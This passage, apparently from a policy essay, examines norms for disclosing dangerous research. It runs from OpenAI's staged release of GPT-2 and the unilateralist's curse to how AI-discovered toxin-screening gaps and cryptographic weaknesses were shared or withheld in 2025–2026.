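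Critics also complained that outsiders could not check OpenAI's claims. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at the same magazine, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that researchers must be able to replicate extraordinary claims. He wrote that people would believe OpenAI this time because of its reputation, but that it had earned that reputation through earlier open work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had published a list of general risks without a rigorous assessment and had let a few journalists use the full model while refusing academics.

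Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, argued in a discussion covered by VentureBeat that the policy would set back students and researchers with few resources while doing little to stop malicious users from reproducing the model (*Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, 2019). Sam Bowman of New York University, whom OpenAI had thanked for comments on a draft of its announcement, told Axios that the decision "feels like a worst-of-both-worlds compromise" (*Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, 2019).

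The secrecy also brought publicity. The *Guardian* told readers to brace for "the robot apocalypse", and several researchers accused OpenAI of staging a stunt. Whatever its motives, OpenAI had created what Bostrom called an attention hazard, because anyone who wanted to automate propaganda now knew where to start.

Zhang thought publicity could be a defence against deceptive technologies, which work by fooling people, but not against destructive ones, such as engineered viruses. Knowing about Photoshop makes people doubt a strange photograph, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. Stalin's censors had altered photographs successfully when few people knew it was possible. The argument is stronger for a single striking fake than for spam, where the harm comes from volume. People who learn to doubt everything may also stop believing true reports. Zhang still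 accepted a short delay before the release of an especially dangerous deceptive technology, provided the developer committed to a date.

OpenAI defended the decision partly as practice for later ones. It called it "an experiment", said it was not sure the decision was right, and argued that AI researchers would eventually have to address publication norms. In November it described the completed process as a test case for the developers of future powerful models.

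The low level of observed misuse cannot settle this dispute, because it could mean either that the delay gave people time to prepare or that the model was never very dangerous. The most informative period began on 22 August, when Gokaslan and Cohen publicly released a full-size model. OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse eleven weeks later, which slightly favours the critics. But eleven weeks is short, and unreliable detectors would have missed much of any misuse.

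The staged release could be useful as a rehearsal even if GPT-2 was harmless. Four universities and institutes studied the full model before its release, which preserved some outside checking, although OpenAI chose the checkers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted a similar staged approach for their own text generator. But other researchers lost months of access, and a warning that seems exaggerated may make people less willing to believe the next one.

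### When any one group can publish

Each group that replicated GPT-2 could decide alone whether to release its copy, just as Joliot-Curie's group could defeat Szilard's plan in 1939 by publishing. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any one of several well-meaning parties can act alone, the one that most underestimates the harm tends to decide for all.

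Suppose that five groups hold a result that would do more harm than good if published, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all five withhold it is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes it is about 41 per cent. This is about four times the chance of publication if only one group had the result, even though every group is fairly careful.

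The risk is smaller if the groups tend to make the same mistakes. If all five rely on one flawed study, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication falls back to 10 per cent. If their mistakes are only partly correlated, the chance is somewhere in between.

A veto changes the outcome much more. If any group can block publication, a harmful result is published only when all five misjudge it, which happens once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent. With perfectly correlated errors the chance is still 10 per cent, so a veto helps little when the groups tend to make the same mistakes. But if each group also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmless result dangerous, the veto will block about 41 per cent of harmless results. A majority vote among five independent groups would err less than 1 per cent of the time in either direction.

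Nobody had a formal veto over publishing GPT-2, but persuasion sometimes prevented a release. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model of the full size and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other people, as he explained in *Addendum* (2019). He believed his model was weaker than the original, but thought that releasing it would undermine his message. Gokaslan and Cohen released their model, so the public could download one despite Leahy's decision. Their release illustrates how one group can decide for everyone, but without evidence that it did harm, it is not an example of the unilateralist's curse.

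### Rules for researchers and conferences

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, began working with OpenAI on publication norms in 2019. In 2021 it issued six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It asked individual researchers to disclose more in their papers, including possible harmful consequences, and to make discussing such consequences normal. It asked research leaders to review the consequences earlier in a project and to commend staff who identified bad ones. It asked conferences and journals to make engagement with consequences a criterion of peer review, and to set up a separate review process for papers that raised concerns about risk.

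The H5N1 projects had lacked this kind of early review. But none of the six recommendations gave anyone a veto across institutions, so they could reduce each group's errors without removing the unilateralist's curse.

Conferences had already started to set rules. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact. In 2021 it replaced this with a checklist that asked about negative social impacts, and reviewers could refer papers to ethics specialists. These rules make authors consider harm before a paper is accepted, but they apply only to work submitted to the conference, so they would not have covered OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 on its own website.

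### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Publishing a finding can help people misuse it and can also help others defend against misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, argued that the balance between these effects varies between fields. It depends on whether attackers would obtain the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether defenders can find a fix and spread it widely.

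Software flaws often meet the conditions that favour publication. Attackers may well discover a flaw on their own, and once the manufacturer learns of it, programmers can write a patch and send it to millions of computers. No such patch can stop people from believing a convincing fake. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had adopted the conclusions of the older debate about software flaws without establishing that the same conditions held.

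The EFF had noticed the same difference in 2019. OpenAI had called its decision "responsible disclosure", the security industry's term for keeping a flaw quiet until the manufacturer has fixed it. The EFF replied that GPT-2 had no manufacturer to warn, and concluded that society should have the model sooner because society was what had to adapt. Shevlane and Dafoe instead think the lack of a patch weakens the case for publication. Which view is right depends on whether public awareness is itself an effective defence, as Zhang believed it was for Photoshop.

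*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) built two of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors into a mathematical model of open-weight release, in which a developer lets anyone download an AI model's weights. If the developer withholds them, skilled adversaries such as state agencies may still steal the weights, build their own model or use a foreign one. Defenders look for substitutes too, and each group finds one at a constant average rate of λ per year, so the chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). Multiplying this chance by how useful the capability is to that group gives what release would add.

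Commey's illustration assumes that skilled adversaries obtain a substitute for a withheld capability at a rate of 0.95 a year, and defenders at 0.70. After one year, about 39 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders would still lack one. Withholding therefore delays defenders more than skilled adversaries, and release helps defenders more if the capability is equally useful to both. Anandkumar had made a similar point about students. But unskilled attackers have almost no other way to get the capability, so they gain nearly all of it from a release, and withholding can still be the better policy if they would do enough damage.

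A developer could instead give selected defenders a head start. This works only if they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, adversaries find a substitute at rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of success is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)). With slow defenders (μ = 0.5 per year) and fast adversaries (λ = 4 per year), a one-year head start succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. Extending it indefinitely barely helps, because the adversaries usually find a substitute within the first year, before the defenders have deployed protection.

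Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions tested. Controlled access came out best in 32.3 per cent of combinations when Commey widened the range and in only 7.7 per cent when Commey narrowed it. Nobody has measured the most important inputs, including how long adversaries and defenders take to find substitutes, so the model is more useful for deciding what a developer should have to estimate than for choosing a policy.

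### Safety reasons and business reasons

A company may prefer secrecy even when it doesn't delay attackers. Commey pointed out that controlled access protects subscription revenue and usage data whether or not it improves security. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method from the 98-page technical report because of "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Lightning AI CEO slams OpenAI's GPT-4 paper as masquerading as research* (2023).

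Other companies also became more secretive. Technology firms had spent a decade recruiting academics by promising they could keep publishing, but Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* (2024) described how firms were sharing less about new models. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Such an embargo guards against what Bostrom called a competitiveness hazard, and outsiders can't tell from it whether a paper would endanger the public.

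Openness can also serve business interests. In October 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the board that the company release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (email from the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, quoted in Willison 2026). By 2026 Altman was accusing a rival, Anthropic, of what OpenAI had been accused of over GPT-2. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026) quotes him calling Anthropic's talk of danger "incredible marketing".

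Outsiders can check whether a company's safety explanation fits what it withholds, even though they cannot observe its motives. Commey proposed that a developer state whom the restriction will delay, what substitutes those people have, what protection others will deploy in the meantime and what would make it reconsider the decision. Companies that withhold information for business reasons rarely give such answers, and they tend to withhold details that competitors want but attackers do not need. For example, a spammer using GPT-4 did not need to know how much computing power was used to train it, though OpenAI could argue that such details help others build powerful models without safeguards.

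By these standards, OpenAI's safety case for GPT-2 was incomplete in February 2019 and improved afterwards. OpenAI named the misuses it feared, promised a review in six months, gave outside researchers the full model, published results relevant to its decision and eventually released everything. For GPT-4, it set no date for disclosing the details it withheld, while selling access to the model. Its safety reason may still be true, since a company can profit from withholding something dangerous. To find out, someone independent of the company has to examine what it withheld and be free to say publicly if the danger is exaggerated.

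## Sharing part of a finding: AI results on toxins and cryptography, 2025–2026

The plan to redact the H5N1 papers failed partly because nobody had a way to share the dangerous details with only some readers. Between October 2025 and December 2026, researchers handled five sensitive findings in five different ways. One finding was about toxins and four were about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. Publishing a finding spreads it, earns the researchers credit and lets others check it, and each approach preserved a different mix of these benefits.

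| Finding | What became public | Who could check it | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-designed toxins, October 2025 | General method and results | Approved applicants | Approved applicants |
| Google's quantum circuits, March 2026 | The circuits' size and a zero-knowledge proof | Anyone, on size and function only | Google |
| Attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, July 2026 | Full paper and working code | HAWK's designers from June, then anyone | Anyone, but no production system used HAWK |
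| Attack on lattice problems, November 2026 | Full papers and machine-checked proofs | Selected cryptographers from 16 November, anyone from 30 November | Anyone, but the attack costs far too much to run |
| Weaknesses in current cryptography, December 2026 | Their existence, and advice to change systems | The US government and people briefed in confidence | The two companies and whoever has the details |

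### Vetted readers for the toxin data

Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. A Microsoft-led group including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025) that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some of this software no longer recognised them. The researchers made none of the toxins and relied on computer predictions of which designs would still work. They warned the software's suppliers before publishing, and the improved software missed about 3 per cent of the designs that looked most likely to work.

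The researchers published their general method and results but gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. IBBIS asks applicants who they are and why they want the material, and it sets stricter conditions for the more dangerous parts. The H5N1 board had no such system of tiered access.

Restricting access to the sequences deals with the data hazard, but every reader of the paper still learned that AI can get dangerous orders past screening, so it mattered that the suppliers had already improved their software. A scientist who doubts the 3 per cent figure can apply for the data, but everyone else has to trust IBBIS to grant access to critics as readily as to allies.

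### Google's zero-knowledge proof

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, messaging and most cryptocurrencies. It depends on a mathematical problem that a large enough quantum computer could solve, though nobody has built one that large. In March 2026 a Google-led team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a common type of key in minutes. Earlier estimates were about 20 times higher.

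In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) gave the size of their quantum circuits (the sequences of operations that the machine would perform) but withheld the circuits themselves. The team had published complete designs for earlier attacks of this kind. They published the size because they feared that owners of vulnerable systems would delay replacing them if they overestimated how large a machine an attacker needed. But the size alone would have been hard to believe, and false alarms can damage a cryptocurrency, whose value depends partly on public confidence. In Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote that they had consulted the US government, and they urged other teams to adopt the same method.

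Google's zero-knowledge proof concerns one step of the attack, the addition of two points on an elliptic curve, which accounts for most of the cost. It shows that Google has a circuit of a stated size that performs this step correctly on most inputs. The proof works as follows:

1. Google publishes a digital fingerprint of the secret circuit. Any change to the circuit would change the fingerprint, so Google cannot swap in a different circuit later.
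2. A public program derives 9,024 test inputs from the circuit itself, which prevents Google from choosing inputs that the circuit happens to handle well.
3. The program simulates the circuit on every input, measures its size, and halts with an error if any answer is wrong or the circuit is too large.
4. Special software runs this program and produces a short proof that it finished without an error. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the circuit.

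A circuit that gave wrong answers on 1 per cent of inputs would have a 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ chance of passing every test, which is less than one in 10³⁹. A circuit that failed on only 0.1 per cent would pass about once in 8,300 attempts, so a cheat could keep making trivial changes until one version passed. The test therefore rules out circuits with many errors but not those with very few. That is enough here, because the attack still works if the addition step occasionally fails.

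The proof covers only part of the attack. Babbush and colleagues used ordinary published reasoning to get from the resources needed for one addition to the total, and their figures for physical qubits and running time depend on assumptions about future hardware. The proof also reveals two general design choices, both common in earlier work. Rival teams can learn from it that a circuit this small exists, which Bostrom would have classed as an idea hazard.

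In April the security company Trail of Bits produced a valid-looking proof of an even better circuit, which was not a genuine quantum circuit. The company explains in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that it exploited programming errors in Google's checker. Google fixed the errors, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits could find the errors only because Google had published the checker with good instructions. It concluded that a zero-knowledge proof moves trust from scientific experts to software and its programmers, and that such a proof cannot replace eventual publication.

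Other researchers can confirm Google's result but cannot build on it, and in Merton's account building on results was the main purpose of sharing. The article *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits "private"* quotes Justin Drake, one of the paper's co-authors, who told readers to assume that the best algorithms would now go unpublished for "moral or commercial reasons, or because of government pressure". It also quotes the investor Nic Carter, who likened Google's decision to the secrecy over fission research in 1940. But Breit's committee let a few physicists read and check whole papers, while Google let everybody verify one claim without giving outside experts a circuit to read.

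### Full publication after a short delay

Anthropic took a more traditional course with HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptographic standards in the United States, was considering HAWK in a competition for "post-quantum" schemes, meaning ones that quantum computers should not be able to break. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

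Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published the paper and code on 28 July. The code breaks only a small practice version of the scheme. The attack cuts the expected work for that version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, and The Hacker News reported an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The full-size versions remained impractical to attack. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, because keys large enough to restore its security would have made it uncompetitive.

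Publication was an easy choice because no production system used HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was still choosing post-quantum replacements for its current codes.

The HAWK attack was also unusually easy to check. Anyone can run the code, recover a key and see whether it signs a message. On the same day, Anthropic published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but nobody can run that attack in full because it needs an impossible amount of data. Claude found the method in a week, and two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then spent nearly a month satisfying themselves that it was correct. If models produce such results faster than experts can examine them, private review will become a bottleneck, as Anthropic has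 predicted, and restricting each finding to a few reviewers will make the bottleneck worse.

Anthropic's next disclosure concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's main post-quantum standards rely on hard lattice problems, so a weakness in them could have mattered a great deal. Anthropic shared its results with the US government and several independent cryptographers on 16 November, then published four papers on 30 November, with proofs that the Lean proof checker had verified. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company published so that outside researchers could check the work.

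Lean can verify that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to judge whether the theorem is dangerous. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, assessed the danger of the lattice attack. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the NIST standards this way would take well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, far more than older attacks need. The group still expected the method to improve. It also asked AI companies to share their failed attacks, because a system that has resisted a serious attack deserves more trust.

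Even a two-week delay allowed speculation to grow. The *Guardian* reported on 28 November that AI companies were holding important cryptographic findings, and the announcement of the review group added to it. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, nevertheless defended waiting as part of responsible communication. The lattice papers support this view, since the expert assessment appeared on the same day as the alarming result.

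### The weaknesses that two companies withheld

In July, after describing the HAWK attack, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in a system people were using. The public learned of such a case on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It explained that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (release reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). In a joint statement with the White House cyber office and the civilian cybersecurity agency, the NSA added that there was no immediate, widespread threat. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice that day.

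On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies described the weaknesses as flaws in the underlying mathematics, unrelated to the lattice papers and absent from NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name any affected algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

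The main argument for withholding the methods is that defenders need time. Replacing a cryptographic algorithm takes much longer than patching an ordinary bug, because it means changing browsers, servers, bank cards and many other devices, and their makers have to agree on the replacement. Until they finish, a published attack could help anyone with enough computing power. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. New cryptography cannot protect messages already copied, so keeping the attack secret may remain useful even after the replacement.

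The argument against sharing only part of a finding is that outsiders cannot judge the danger. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security researcher, describes experts trying to guess the affected algorithms from limited information. One engineer inferred a candidate from the systems that the NSA's guidance singled out. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said he had been briefed, and he told people to assume that the two most common families of public-key cryptography were affected. A former NSA official said people were reading too much into the advice. Soghoian fears that organisations will break important systems by rushing to change their cryptography, and wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to discuss what they are told.

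Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. His assurance is weaker evidence than a separate examination by people free to publish their reasoning, because the NSA had briefed his agency. The NSA also breaks codes, and it may want to use a weakness that it is advising others to protect themselves against. Kantrowitz made a similar complaint about the NSA in 1989.

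The two companies are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that nobody can use them to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is a sensible precaution against criminals, but it denies outside cryptographers the tools most likely to help them check the claim.

On 4 December, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, denied that the foundations of digital security were crumbling (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She called responsible disclosure "essential" when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly if people need time to assess it and protect themselves. But she opposed slowing down discovery itself. She argued that cryptography owes much of its strength to open inquiry, independent review and determined attempts to break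 it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser the next day to defend testing their models for such abilities. Her article supports that testing and a period of secrecy, but not indefinite secrecy. She also has a financial interest, which the article discloses. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products and would suffer if customers lost faith in cryptography.

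Her distinction soon mattered in practice. Axios's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reported on 6 December that the administration had asked the companies to pause this research and that it was unclear whether all of them had. The next day, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused, and that the NSA was considering rules that could require security clearances and let the agency see findings first. Such rules would restrict the search for weaknesses as well as their publication, and would bind only companies the US government can regulate.

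### How long the secret can last

Two laboratories made these discoveries separately within a short period, which suggests that others could do the same once they have comparable models. The strength of this evidence depends on whether both found the same weakness, which the companies have not made clear. If they did, rediscovery is evidently easy for a frontier laboratory. If they found different weaknesses, any single one might stay hidden for longer, but there are probably more to find.

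Commey's model of substitutes, which dealt with withheld AI models, can give a rough idea of the timescale. Suppose that three other groups are working independently and that each would find a particular weakness at an average rate of 0.5 a year. The chance that none of them has found it after t years is e^(−1.5t), which is 47 per cent after six months, 22 per cent after a year and 5 per cent after two years. On these assumptions, Anthropic and OpenAI would have roughly even odds of finishing their own migration before another group found the weakness, while an organisation that needed two years would probably be too late.

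The rate of 0.5 is invented, and nobody outside the companies can replace it with a good estimate. The exact discovery dates would help, because they would show how far apart the two laboratories were, but an adversary might also infer from them how capable a model has to be to make the discovery. The announcement of 2 December has probably raised the rate, since every capable group now knows there is something to find. Theft could also end the secrecy sooner, and Axios reported that intelligence officials worry about China stealing the work.

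Near-simultaneous discovery therefore favors a short period of secrecy over a long one. Defenders have to move quickly because the secret may not last, and if adversaries find the weakness, further secrecy mainly withholds it from defenders and independent critics.

### Navaie's disclosure ladder

Anthropic and OpenAI decided what to reveal in close consultation with the government, and outsiders cannot see how they weighed the reasons. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University had proposed a more accountable procedure in July. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) begins from Merton's norms and argues that claims about AI safety need far more independent checking than they get. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), none cited an independent replication, an audit or an outside test of its main claim. The sample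 is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but even the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is only 27.8 per cent.

Navaie's proposed code has four levels of disclosure, so researchers can choose something between full publication and silence. A review committee with named members would judge claims that a finding is too dangerous to share, and a public log would record what researchers had withheld. Navaie intends the code to make research open to audit and does not claim that it guarantees any system is safe. Navaie wrote the code for AI safety research, but the withheld cryptographic weaknesses are a good test of it.

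Graded disclosure would help most, because it would push Anthropic and OpenAI to defend each omission separately. They have withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the size of the improvement, the methods and the dates, and the case for secrecy is stronger for some of these than for others. Publishing the methods would help attackers far more than it would help most defenders. Naming the algorithms would tell every organisation what to replace first, and experts have already used the official guidance to narrow down the possibilities.

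A committee would be harder to arrange, though CIRG shows that qualified people will serve under their own names and can work quickly. Its members could assess the withheld weaknesses much as they assessed the lattice attack. But they would need permission to publish a dissent, as the H5N1 board did. If the government classified the findings, the members might have to keep quiet about a decision they thought wrong. They also could not stop a foreign laboratory from publishing its own discovery, so the unilateralist's curse would remain.

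The joint statement of 5 December already resembles an entry in Navaie's log, since it records that the findings exist and who made them. A fuller entry would name the reviewers and set a date for reconsidering the decision. It could also include a digital fingerprint of the complete finding, like the one Google published for its circuit, so that the companies could not later change their account of what they had known. The difficulty is deciding when to make the entry. According to Axios, the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer, and an entry made then would have shown adversaries where to look months before the NSA was ready to advise anyone. The committee could seal such an entry until the first public warning, but until then the public would not know there was a decision to question.
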